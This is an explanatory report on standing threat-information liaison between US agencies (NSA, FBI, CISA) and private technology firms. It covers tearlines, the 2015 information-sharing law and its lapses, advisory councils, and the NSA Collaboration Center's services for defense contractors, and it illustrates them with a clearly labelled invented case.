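# Standing Intelligence Liaison Between US Agencies and Private Technology Firms

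## What is intelligence liaison with companies, and when is a warning actionable?

Intelligence liaison between US agencies and private technology firms is a standing arrangement, with named people on both sides, for exchanging threat information. Most of that information concerns foreign governments' hackers, who break into corporate networks, and their spies, who target employees. For example, an agency might tell a software maker that a foreign military unit is exploiting a flaw in its product, and the company might reply with a list of customers whose systems the unit has already entered.

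The United States has several such arrangements. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military and classified networks, opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to work with companies. In 2023 it added an AI Security Center there to help protect AI systems. The FBI runs membership programs for businesses and contacts hacking victims directly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water, plans defenses with technology companies. People who want to place intelligence liaison inside AI companies draw on these arrangements. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a December statement in which the NSA warned of foreign intelligence threats that "are actively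 targeting their models, research, and people."

### What each agency can see

The NSA sees the foreign end of an attack, so it may learn who the hackers are and what they want before they touch an American network. Once they do, it sees less, because it typically isn't allowed to operate inside the country and has no authority to track civilian private networks there, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*. The agency serves the government and the military, and through the Collaboration Center it also serves the defense industrial base, the more than 300,000 companies that supply the military.

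The FBI sees hacking from the victims' side. It has law enforcement, intelligence and national security powers, and when it investigates a break-in, it collects evidence and looks for other victims of the same hackers. It works both to help those victims and to advance the investigation, and these goals can conflict.

CISA serves all 16 federally designated critical infrastructure sectors, but it relies heavily on others to tell it about events on private networks. CISA officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that companies sent very few reports to CISA's voluntary incident-reporting system (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2023). The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) serves a smaller group, defense contractors, but sees network activity more directly because it analyzes contractors' firewall traffic for signs of trouble. More than 1,000 contractors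 also share information through DC3.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, has a view of reporting from all of them, and sets their rules for sharing it. It mainly serves officials, and its influence on companies is mostly indirect. In August 2025, ODNI announced that it would move the core functions of its cyber threat center into other offices. The Cipher Brief criticized the move as a return to the days when agencies kept intelligence to themselves.

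Companies want foreign intercepts and details of other victims' cases, which they can't get alone. The agencies, in turn, need companies' help to see activity on US networks. CBS News' *Secretive NSA opens doors to new "collaboration center" as cyberthreats mount* quotes General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, telling Congress in March 2021, "We can't see all of the dots." Foreign hackers had learned to work from servers inside the United States and finish before investigators could obtain a warrant. Senators repeatedly invited Nakasone to ask for domestic surveillance powers, but he declined, according to Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021). As part of the alternative, company experts would sit beside NSA analysts at the Collaboration Center and describe what they saw on their own networks.

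On December 7, 2026, the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to voluntarily share more cybersecurity information (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Some companies hold back because they fear that the FBI will give what they share to regulators. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, calls that a misconception (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). Separately, one of the main laws protecting companies that share information could lapse.

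### Five things an agency can send

GAO identified 11 methods that 14 federal agencies use to exchange threat information with infrastructure companies, from email bulletins to intrusion detection systems. A company usually receives one of five products through these methods or through the FBI's counterintelligence work.

A general threat briefing describes who is attacking an industry and how. All 14 agencies give such briefings, which can change a company's budget for next year. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that a defender can search for in a few minutes. It can change what a company's security staff do that afternoon, provided the hackers are still using the same address.

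In a vulnerability disclosure, an agency tells a product's maker or the public about a flaw that hackers could use. In January 2020, the NSA disclosed a critical flaw in Windows 10. CBS News noted that the agency would probably once have kept such a discovery for its own spying. Disclosure has an unusually wide reach because a fix protects every customer who installs it, including those who have never dealt with the NSA.

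The remaining two products each concern a particular target. In a victim notification, the government directly tells an organization that it has been, or is about to be, hacked. A defensive briefing is a counterintelligence briefing that tells a person or company how foreign spies may be targeting them. The person who needs it may be a researcher who has a flattering new contact abroad and never reads security bulletins.

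### How a secret becomes a public advisory

Much of the best information starts out classified, and agencies' standard way to share it more widely is a tearline, a version of a classified report with sources and methods removed. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive, requires agencies to write tearlines for the broadest possible readership and keep them consistent with the original. It allows them to omit several categories of information, including anything that identifies a source, material from foreign governments that restrict its use, and counterintelligence information. The last exemption could remove the most important part of a warning about spies.

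In an invented case, the NSA intercepts a call between two foreign intelligence officers on March 1. One says their team has bought a contractor's stolen password and will use it on March 20 to enter the network of Halden Optics, an American company that makes parts for data centers. The officer also reads out the addresses of two servers the team will work from.

| Invented date | Document | What a reader learns | What the writers have removed |
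|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Intercepted call | Speakers, target, stolen account, both servers, date of attack | Nothing |
| March 3 | Classified report | Foreign unit, stolen account, both servers, date of attack, "a US company" | The speakers' names and Halden's name |
| March 11 | Tearline | State hackers plan to use a contractor's password against a US optics firm; one server | The unit, the account, the date, the second server |
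| April 24 | Public advisory | State hackers are abusing contractors' passwords; companies should require a second login step; one server | The industry, and any sign that one company was the target |

Halden's name is removed first because privacy rules treat a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person", and intelligence reports commonly mask the names of US persons. Another agency can ask to have the name unmasked, but that takes effort and sometimes fails. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told GAO that they had difficulty learning the names of transport companies described as targets in classified reports. Without the names, they couldn't warn the companies.

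An FBI analyst reads the report on March 4 and files a routine request for a tearline. This takes a week because ODNI's directive generally requires an answer within seven calendar days. The tearline leaves out the second server because only the two callers knew about it, and they would realize that someone had been listening if its address appeared in an American bulletin. The six weeks before the advisory are spent collecting similar cases, writing advice and getting approval from lawyers and other agencies. By April 24 the hackers have been inside Halden for five weeks.

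Only the seven days come from a rule; the other intervals are made up, but they aren't exaggerated. Officials from an industry council complained to GAO that the FBI had sent a notice in March 2022 about attacks on election officials that took place in October 2021. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017), written with two other inspectors general, shows how such delays can arise, though it covers terrorism, not hacking. Homeland Security officers in the field sent their draft reports to a headquarters branch, where ten senior officers reviewed everything. Four more offices then checked each draft for privacy, legal and similar problems. Those offices had two business days each and, by their own partial figures, needed less than one. The headquarters branch seemed to be the bottleneck, but nobody could be sure because the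 department had no formal system for tracking drafts. One product written jointly with three state centers took about two years.

Halden could have heard much sooner. For an imminent threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure, the directive requires an answer to a tearline request within 24 hours, and an agency whose request is refused can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. Suppose the FBI analyst marks the request urgent on March 4 and gets Halden's name unmasked just as quickly. An agent could then call the company on March 5 and tell it to reset one contractor's password. The call would reveal very little about the NSA's methods and would be far more useful to Halden than the advisory. The slow version is delayed mostly because nobody treats the masked company as a potential victim that needs a warning by a deadline, and less because of classification.

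### Five tests of a warning

A warning is actionable when it reaches a company able to act, gives it new information, arrives in time, suits the staff who have to use it, and leads to action.

Reaching the right company is difficult partly because there are so many. "We cannot communicate with 300,000 DIB companies on any given day," Morgan Adamski, then chief of the Collaboration Center, said of the defense industrial base in a talk that MeriTalk reported. The NSA therefore works with the largest cybersecurity companies, which can pass protection on to their own customers. Agriculture officials told GAO they face a similar difficulty because their sector ranges from conglomerates to family farms, many of which have no direct contact with the department.

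Whether a warning is new depends on who receives it. A bulletin about a hacking group may be new to a parts maker with a dozen employees but not to a security firm that has tracked the group for months. Agencies also can't assume they know more than industry. Private firms, not the government, revealed the hacking campaigns that senators questioned Nakasone about in 2021.

Whether a warning comes in time depends on when the hackers act, and sometimes on when the government plans to act against them. An agency that warns a victim may also alert the hackers and spoil a later operation. Leatherman described the FBI's current posture as "Share until it hurts" and said that staff must justify withholding a warning now for the sake of an operation 90 days away, though his remarks are a statement of intent.

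Many warnings reach companies but are not usable. Transportation Department officials told GAO that only companies with security-cleared staff could attend certain classified briefings. A cleared executive may still be unable to repeat the details to the engineer who runs the firewall. Other recipients found unclassified bulletins too vague and asked for specific indicators, with instructions for using them. Some infrastructure operators have only 10 to 15 employees and almost nobody who works on security.

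Small actions count, such as resetting a password. Searching the logs and finding nothing also counts, because the company learns something about its own network. The result of this test depends as much on the company as on the agency, so a good warning can fail it because the company was short of staff.

These requirements conflict. Removing secrets from a report lets more people read it but gives them less information to act on. Checking the report more carefully makes it more reliable but delays it. Whether a warning is actionable can also depend on who receives it. Halden's advisory of April 24 is useless as a warning to Halden, but another company that reads it might find the same weakness in its own contractor accounts and fix it before anyone breaks in.

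### Why the published numbers don't settle the matter

Agencies mostly publish counts of activity. The NSA (2024) reported more than 1,000 partners for the Collaboration Center's free services to defense contractors, and an anniversary article in HSToday credited the center with "thousands of analytic exchanges" in a year. A membership count shows who could receive a warning, but it can overstate or understate the center's reach. A thousand contractors are well under 1 percent of the defense industrial base, yet a single large security company can shield thousands of firms that never signed up. The number of reports or indicators sent is no better a guide, because an address that hackers abandoned last month adds as much to the total as one they are using today.

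Even official reviews reach different conclusions, depending on what the reviewers ask. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by the intelligence community's inspector general that agencies had shared threat information "in a timely and adequate manner", as the 2015 information-sharing law required. In GAO's interviews, published the same year, 10 of 21 organizations named late sharing as a problem and 9 named a lack of actionable information. An inspector can find that agencies complied with the statute even when a recipient who waited five months is dissatisfied. However, 14 of the 21 organizations were federal agencies, so the interviews mostly record the senders' view of the problem.

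GAO had asked recipients much earlier. Of 56 industry representatives, 27 percent said the government was giving them timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). The survey comes closer to the right measure than any membership figure, but it was small and is ten years older than the Collaboration Center. In 2023 GAO urged the White House's cyber office to adopt outcome measures. The office agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation. The Record reported that the FBI's cyber division plans to judge its new strategy, published in September 2026, by the same metrics as the rest of the bureau.

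Secrecy would still limit better measures. A company that stops an intrusion after a tip usually can't describe the tip without exposing its source, and it may not want customers to know how close the hackers came. When the Collaboration Center let reporters visit in 2021, Adamski would not name its partners or say how many there were. The public therefore learns only of successes that an agency or company chose to disclose. Failures are even harder to find. The transport companies whose names TSA could not unmask had no way of knowing that anyone held a warning about them, so they had no reason to complain about not receiving it.

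## What does the law let agencies and companies tell each other?

A company can usually tell the government about an attack, but doing so can create legal risks. A customer whose data appears in the company's logs could sue, competitors who share information with each other could face an antitrust claim, and a reporter could request the file under public-records law. Congress tried to remove these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", but the Act is older than the agency CISA, and the shared initials are a coincidence.

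### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. It defines indicators broadly enough to include software flaws and ways to get past a security control. A defensive measure is something that blocks an attack, such as a filter rule. Companies may share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Agencies must have procedures for sharing what they know in classified and unclassified form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives an indicator has no duty to act on it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out.

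Before sharing information about a threat, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If an employee receives a fraudulent email, for example, the company could normally share the sender's address and the malicious link but would remove the employee's name.

A company that follows these rules can't be sued for sharing the information, antitrust law doesn't apply to the exchange, and the information is exempt from federal and state public-records requests. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), the company also keeps any legal privilege over what it shares, and the Act limits how the government can use the information for regulatory enforcement. These limits support Leatherman's view that companies are wrong to fear the FBI will help regulators punish them, at least when the Act covers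 the information.

The statute generally protects a company from lawsuits for sharing an indicator with the government only if the company uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. It makes exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already submitted and for contacts with the company's own regulator. An engineer who first describes an attack to an NSA analyst by phone may therefore get the statute's other protections but not immunity from lawsuits.

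The Act also covers only attacks on computers. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system", so it probably doesn't cover a tip that a foreign intelligence officer has befriended a researcher at a conference. Its treatment of AI is less clear. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which may look to the stronger model's owner like ordinary use by many paying customers.

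### The privacy objections

Privacy groups and some technology companies opposed the bill in 2015, and Senator Ron Wyden called it "a surveillance bill by another name". One of their main complaints was that a company has to remove only the personal data it knows about. A company that barely looks at a large batch of logs may not know that they contain customers' messages. Wyden proposed making companies remove unnecessary personal data wherever feasible, but the Senate rejected the amendment by 55 votes to 41.

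Critics also worried about where the data would go. DHS passes indicators to other agencies, including the NSA, and the government may use them to investigate some crimes, such as identity fraud and theft of trade secrets. The Act also authorizes sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides the Wiretap Act and other privacy statutes. An article on Mondaq defends this wording on the grounds that it removed the threat of frivolous lawsuits, but the wording can also prevent a customer with a serious complaint from suing.

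Supporters replied that sharing is voluntary and that most indicators are technical. They can now also cite recent inspector general reviews, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not find that anyone had shared personal data in violation of the Act. That is good evidence of compliance, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because a company that sends personal data unknowingly hasn't broken the rule. A stricter rule would require staff to check more material before sending it, though, and the hackers might move to new servers in the meantime.

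### Two lapses and a series of extensions

Congress included an expiry date because of concerns about the Act's powers, according to Lawfare. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and on November 12 Congress extended it through January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It then lapsed for four days before a funding bill revived it through September 30, 2026, as Inside Privacy reported. A stopgap bill later moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap that would extend the Act again and fund the government through March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

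A longer renewal has wide support. In November, 35 business groups asked for 10 years, and the House put a 10-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, though the Senate did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Trump administration also wants a long renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which he accuses the agency CISA of doing. This objection has little to do with the privacy debate of 2015. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act. Paul will give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of a 10-year extension,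 to replace him.

There is little evidence that companies shared less during the lapses. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. However, Daniel's association consists of companies already committed to sharing, which are among the least likely to stop. The lapses are also a poor test of what would happen if the Act expired permanently. One lasted only four days, and the other coincided with a government shutdown, which could have disrupted sharing anyway. Daniel noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, but attributed this to staff and budget cuts.

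### Private meetings between officials and companies

Companies and officials also need to talk as a group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires officials to hold open meetings when they seek advice from a group of outsiders, but discussing weaknesses in the power grid openly could make them easier to exploit. In 2006, DHS set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from the 1972 law. Under CIPAC, each infrastructure sector had one council of companies and trade associations and another of government agencies, and the two could meet in private.

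In November 2024, CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* announced that CIPAC would continue. The new administration terminated it in March 2025, with little explanation beyond saying that it wasn't flexible enough. Several industry representatives later said that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that many infrastructure operators also lost access to threat intelligence and other federal support. These accounts give no numbers, but they are more direct evidence of lost communication than any from the 2015 Act's lapses. Agencies could still speak to companies one at a time, because the open-meeting rules apply to groups.

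DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on July 1, 2026. It has councils for individual sectors, cross-sector problems, industries and regions. CISA manages it and approves the members. The agency was still setting it up in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

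ANCHOR-CI is also exempt from the open-meeting rules, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop describes the exemption as a key difference between them. Some industry representatives complain that the new body lacks CIPAC's liability protections and lasts only two years at a time. Both complaints may overstate the change, because the same section of the Homeland Security Act authorizes both bodies. That section lets DHS waive the open-meeting rules and requires renewal every two years, but it grants no immunity from lawsuits. CIPAC's members probably owed much of their legal protection to other laws, including the 2015 Act, and to the privacy of their meetings.

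### The delayed incident-reporting rule

Once its rule is final, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered infrastructure companies to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

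The government has not published the final text, so companies don't know how far CISA has narrowed the proposal. Many had asked the agency to cover fewer organizations and avoid duplicating other reporting rules. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

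The rule could help CISA warn other companies, because CIRCIA tells the agency to review reports of ongoing threats immediately and send out anonymized indicators. But a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, so foreign intelligence will remain important against hackers who hide well. The Congressional Research Service treats compulsory reports as an addition to voluntary sharing, not a replacement.

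### What each agency may do on its own authority

Private companies work with the NSA by consent, and non-disclosure agreements set many of the terms, including at the Collaboration Center. Such an agreement can require a company to keep the NSA's information secret and the NSA to protect the company's business data. Because it is only a contract, it can't entitle an engineer without a security clearance to see classified material or exempt a company from privacy law when it hands over customers' data. To share that data lawfully, the company needs the 2015 Act or an exception in the privacy statutes.

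Some of the intelligence behind warnings comes from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. That authority expired earlier in 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027, when the last annual court certification ends, according to Matishak.

An FBI agent can phone a company to warn it, but the agent may also be investigating the case. A company that calls for advice may therefore become a witness, and prosecutors can seek a subpoena or warrant for records it doesn't volunteer. The 2015 Act limits how the government may use the indicators a company shares, but those limits don't cover everything else its staff tell an agent. Grand jury secrecy and sealed court orders may also keep an agent from telling the next likely victim about evidence from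 another victim's network, even if none of it is classified.

CISA has fewer powers to compel companies, so it depends more on promises of confidentiality. Its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program can keep voluntary reports from public disclosure. Since 2021, CISA has also been able to subpoena internet providers for the identities of customers with vulnerable equipment, so that it can warn those customers.

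### Does anyone have a duty to warn a company?

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, gives US intelligence agencies a duty to warn people of some threats. When an agency obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping, it must warn the intended victim or someone responsible for protecting them, whether or not the victim is American. If officials are unsure whether a threat qualifies, they should treat it as if it does. They can waive the duty in certain cases, such as when a warning would unduly endanger intelligence sources, but they must document the decision.

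The directive doesn't mention theft, economic loss or damage to computers. If an agency learned that a foreign service planned to kidnap an American engineer, it would have to try to warn the engineer. It would have no such duty under the directive if the service planned to bribe the engineer or steal the company's designs. The directive also wouldn't have required anyone to warn Halden Optics, the invented company, that foreign hackers had bought its contractor's password. A cyberattack meant to kill, for example by disabling hospital equipment, might trigger the duty to warn.

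The closest equivalent for hacking is Executive Order 13636, which President Obama issued in February 2013. It required officials to produce timely unclassified reports that identified specific targets of cyber threats, and to set up a process for getting those reports to the targets quickly, while protecting intelligence sources and ongoing investigations. The order covers the kind of warning Halden needed, but it is weaker than the duty to warn of threats to life. It doesn't require officials to settle doubtful cases in the company's favor or to document each decision not to warn, and a company can't enforce it in court.

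## How does the NSA work with defense contractors?

The NSA works with defense contractors mainly through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Before the center opened in December 2020, the agency usually relied on other agencies to pass its information about hackers to companies. In SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*, Morgan Adamski, then the center's chief, says the NSA wanted its specialists to speak directly to the people defending company networks, because "the conversation is really where the value is." At an event MeriTalk covered, Adamski called some older partnerships "a black hole" in which agencies sent out information without context and companies sent in information to little effect.

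### An office outside the fence

The center occupies 36,000 square feet of a business park outside the NSA's fence, according to the NSA's review of its 2021 cybersecurity work. The space is unclassified, so analysts can meet there with engineers who have no security clearance. The NSA still has to remove classified details from its information before sharing it. Much of the contact takes place online, on whatever service a company already uses, such as Microsoft Teams or Slack.

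The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which is responsible for helping its suppliers manage security risks. The NSA says its authority to exchange information with companies comes from section 1642(b) of the 2019 defense authorization act and a 2020 delegation of authority concerning the defense industrial base. Because of this military connection, a water utility can't sign up for the center's free services unless it works for the military.

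Bailey Bickley, the NSA's chief of defense for the industrial base, told ClearanceJobs that the arrangement is "entirely voluntary". Companies that enroll don't have to report break-ins to the center, though their defense contracts may require them to report to someone else.

### Free services for small contractors

Small businesses make up about 70 percent of the defense industrial base. Many have drawings or specifications that a foreign military would like to steal, and few can afford a security team. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four services that the Defense Department pays for. Any company can enroll if it has a current defense contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information.

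The simplest service is a web filter called Protective DNS. When an employee clicks on a link, the computer looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS). The filter checks each lookup against lists of malicious sites and blocks the connection if it finds a match. A commercial provider runs the filter and combines commercial lists with one from the NSA. In 2023, the NSA was adding hundreds of indicators a week to its list, drawn from foreign intercepts, its own analysis, and tips from companies, allies and other agencies. The government had already tried filtering contractors' traffic with NSA intelligence in a 2011 pilot.

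The filter suits companies that have no staff to run it. The NSA quotes the owner of a parts manufacturer with 8 to 32 workers as saying that setup took 15 minutes. In return, the NSA receives data about the lookups and searches it for signs of how foreign hackers are targeting contractors. By May 2024, the filter was handling 70 million lookups a day. With the companies' consent, the data gives the NSA a view of private American networks that it otherwise lacks. The data may also reveal which sites employees visit, so contractors have to trust the agency to use it only for security.

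The scanning service, which the NSA calls attack surface management, finds the systems a company has exposed to the internet and checks them for flaws. The company gets a list of flaws to fix, starting with those hackers are most likely to exploit. The NSA also checks every day whether hackers have started using any publicly known flaw. If they have, it searches its inventory for customers with that flaw and alerts them. In its review for 2023, the NSA reported sending more than 550 such notices and getting responses to 80 percent of them. The agency treats this as proof that companies are fixing flaws before hackers use them, but a company can reply to a notice without fixing anything.

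Contractors can also use a secure channel, which they can open on a phone, to receive non-public threat reports and send questions to NSA analysts. This service is less suited to the smallest companies because the NSA offers to connect its team with a customer's "cyber threat analysts", and a parts maker with a dozen employees is unlikely to have any.

In the newest service, AI software attacks a company's internal network as a hacker would, then attacks again after a repair to check that the repair worked. Companies in a small pilot found more than 25,000 flaws this way and quickly fixed thousands of the serious ones, according to the NSA's review for fiscal 2024. The agency launched three other pilots in 2023, for cloud security, fraudulent emails and searching networks for intruders, but none of them is among the four services it now offers.

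### Analyst exchange with large companies

The NSA has a different arrangement with large technology and security companies. NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* lists the kinds of companies the agency wants to work with, including cloud and internet providers, makers of security software, and firms that investigate break-ins. The NSA vets each company and signs a non-disclosure agreement with it. Analysts on both sides then exchange what they know about particular hackers. In early 2024, about 100 of the center's roughly 850 partners were large businesses.

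Adamski described to SIGNAL Media how the NSA shares a lead. Staff choose the companies that could do the most with it, based on their abilities, what they can see and who their customers are. They pick out the details a defender could use and lower their classification as far as possible. Then they post them in a "collaboration channel", which may include one company or much of an industry. Adamski said this takes "minutes and hours", down from "weeks and months". If so, it is much faster than the seven days intelligence agencies generally have to answer a routine tearline request. The NSA has not published the times needed to check Adamski's claim.

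Some of the center's work with industry is slower. In 2023, it hosted a working group where companies compared ways of using decoy systems to study hackers. It also helps run the Enduring Security Framework, in which agencies and companies write joint guidance on subjects such as protecting software supply chains. The framework operated under CIPAC, so it lost its protection for private meetings when CIPAC ended.

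Large companies can pass protection on to their customers, so the NSA claims its partnerships have hardened "billions of endpoints", meaning computers, phones and other devices. It doesn't explain how it counts them. The figure could include every device that runs a partner's product, even those no foreign hacker was interested in.

### From an intercept to a fix

In the invented case of Halden Optics, the NSA intercepted a call that revealed two of the hackers' servers. Suppose Halden has no defense work, so it can't enroll in the free services. The NSA can still give one server's address to a large security company with many customers in the optics industry.

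The security company searches its records and finds that the server has been trying stolen passwords at six of its customers. It also finds a second server the hackers are using, which the NSA didn't know about. The company blocks both servers for all its customers and tells the NSA about the second one. The NSA then searches its foreign intelligence for that server's address. If the hackers were also exploiting a software flaw, the software's maker could release a patch. Halden may now be safer if it buys its protection from this company, but nobody has told it that it is a target, so it doesn't know to reset its contractor's password. The hackers could still use that password from a different server.

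The NSA's best-documented case of working with defense contractors is described in its 2023 review. It began when an industry partner noticed Chinese hackers attacking important defense contractors through a flaw that had no patch. The flaw was in products made by Citrix, whose software many companies use to give employees remote access. The NSA sent technical traces of the attack to other contractors so that they could search their own networks. Its scanning service helped show that the hackers were targeting several of them, and the agency spoke to companies daily for two months.

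In December 2022, the NSA published an advisory about the campaign as Citrix released a patch. Within days, the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries fell by almost 25 percent, according to independent researchers whom the NSA cites but doesn't name. This is stronger evidence than most of what the NSA publishes, because the advisory and patch were available to anyone and the estimate came from outside the agency. But about three quarters of the servers remained vulnerable, and some owners would have installed the patch without the advisory. The agency also doesn't say how many contractors the hackers had already breached.

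The Citrix case shows the value of combining what several companies know. The NSA doesn't say what foreign intercepts contributed, so the case doesn't show that they were decisive. The same is true of other cases. In November 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered that Russian hackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds software, and the NSA was among the first organizations FireEye called. In fiscal 2024, a tip from a security company allowed the center to warn contractors that hackers were trying to trick their employees. The center also helped a partner discover that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was targeting a supplier of software to the military.

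Kristina Walter, who later led the center, said industry is "just as important" as other US agencies in building the NSA's picture of threats. Secrecy may make industry's role look larger than it is, because the NSA can describe a company's tip much more freely than an intercepted call.

### Growth and results

The number of partners has grown quickly:

| Date | Partners | Companies using the free services | Source |
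|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Fewer than 10 | Not given | NSA |
| Late 2021 | More than 100 | 40, web filter only | NSA |
| 2022 | More than 300 | Not given | NSA |
| 2023 | More than 750 | More than 600 | NSA |
| May 2024 | More than 1,000 | Not given | NSA |
| Fiscal 2024 | More than 1,300 | 1,000 | NSA |

The latest detailed figures are for fiscal 2024, which ended that September. All the figures come from the NSA, which hasn't always counted the same thing. The 2023 total, for example, includes relationships with government bodies as well as companies. The agency also reported about 35,000 "analytical exchanges" in fiscal 2024, or about 27 per partner. It doesn't define an exchange, so the total could include anything from a one-line reply on Slack to a long investigation.

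The center's disclosures to software makers are easier to check. In 2021, it told Microsoft about five critical flaws in Exchange, the company's email server software, according to NSA (2021). Microsoft then patched them. Chinese hackers were attacking Exchange servers widely that year, but the NSA doesn't say that they were using these flaws, or how long it had known about the flaws before telling Microsoft.

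The web filter's figures are the largest and most confusing. In its first year, the filter handled 3.8 billion lookups and blocked 6.5 million malicious domains. By 2023, the NSA was reporting 10 billion blocks, in a review that elsewhere describes the 10 billion as domains "processed and/or blocked", which could include harmless ones. The number of blocks also isn't a count of attacks, because a single infected computer can try to reach the same site thousands of times.

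The NSA's indicators accounted for 20 million of the 10 billion blocks, or 0.2 percent. The agency says that the activity behind those 20 million would otherwise have gone undetected, but it doesn't explain how it knows. The NSA later reported that its indicators accounted for 3.2 million of the 3.4 million threats blocked for more than 20 suppliers to the US military's European Command, or about 94 percent. The share may be higher because these suppliers attract more foreign government hackers than other contractors do, because the NSA counted differently, or because a few indicators produced most of the blocks.

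A smaller case from fiscal 2024 is better evidence of whether the center's warnings are actionable. The center was helping more than 50 companies that carry cargo and provide airlift for the military when it found that several had software with known flaws that hackers were trying to exploit. The NSA alerted the companies immediately, and within hours they had patched their systems and confirmed that nobody had broken in. By this account, the warning passed all five tests, but the only source is the NSA, which doesn't name the companies or the hackers.

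### Who benefits, and has anyone checked?

The NSA's free services reach well under 1 percent of the 300,000 contractors it usually counts. In its fiscal 2024 review, the agency put the defense industrial base at "more than 100,000" companies, which would raise the share to at most 1 percent. Bickley acknowledged the gap to MeriTalk, calling the industrial base "vast". The NSA added about 400 companies between its 2023 and 2024 reviews, and at that rate it would need more than 700 years to enroll all 300,000.

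The NSA has directed its recruiting at companies that supply priority weapons, make semiconductors, or support operations in the Pacific and Ukraine, rather than trying to enroll every contractor. It may therefore protect a much larger share of the contractors that matter most to the military than of contractors overall. It hasn't published that share, which would be more informative than the total number of companies enrolled.

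Large companies have a clear advantage because they can question NSA analysts about a particular group of hackers and use the answers to improve the products they sell. A small contractor mostly gets a filter and a list of repairs. Concentrating on large companies may still protect more contractors, but a contractor benefits only if it buys from one of the NSA's partners. Companies that Bickley describes as below the "cyber poverty line" may buy very little security from anyone.

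Faster attacks could make the filter more useful relative to conversations between analysts. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA when the center opened and now sits on OpenAI's board, recently cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long hackers take to spread through a network after breaking in. The time fell from hours in 2018 to an average of 29 minutes in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). A lead that the NSA shares within an hour may therefore come too late to contain an attack already under way, though it can still protect the next target. A filter that already has the right address can block a connection instantly.

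No outside evaluator appears to have published a test of whether the center reduces break-ins. A good test would compare enrolled contractors with similar ones that haven't enrolled. This would be difficult, because companies that sign up may already be more careful than the rest, and those with better monitoring may detect more of their break-ins. But the government has much of the data needed for a test. The NSA knows when each company enrolled, and many defense contracts require companies to report cyber incidents. An evaluator could check whether companies reported fewer serious incidents after they joined, and whether those that joined later showed the same change.

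### The 2026 reorganization

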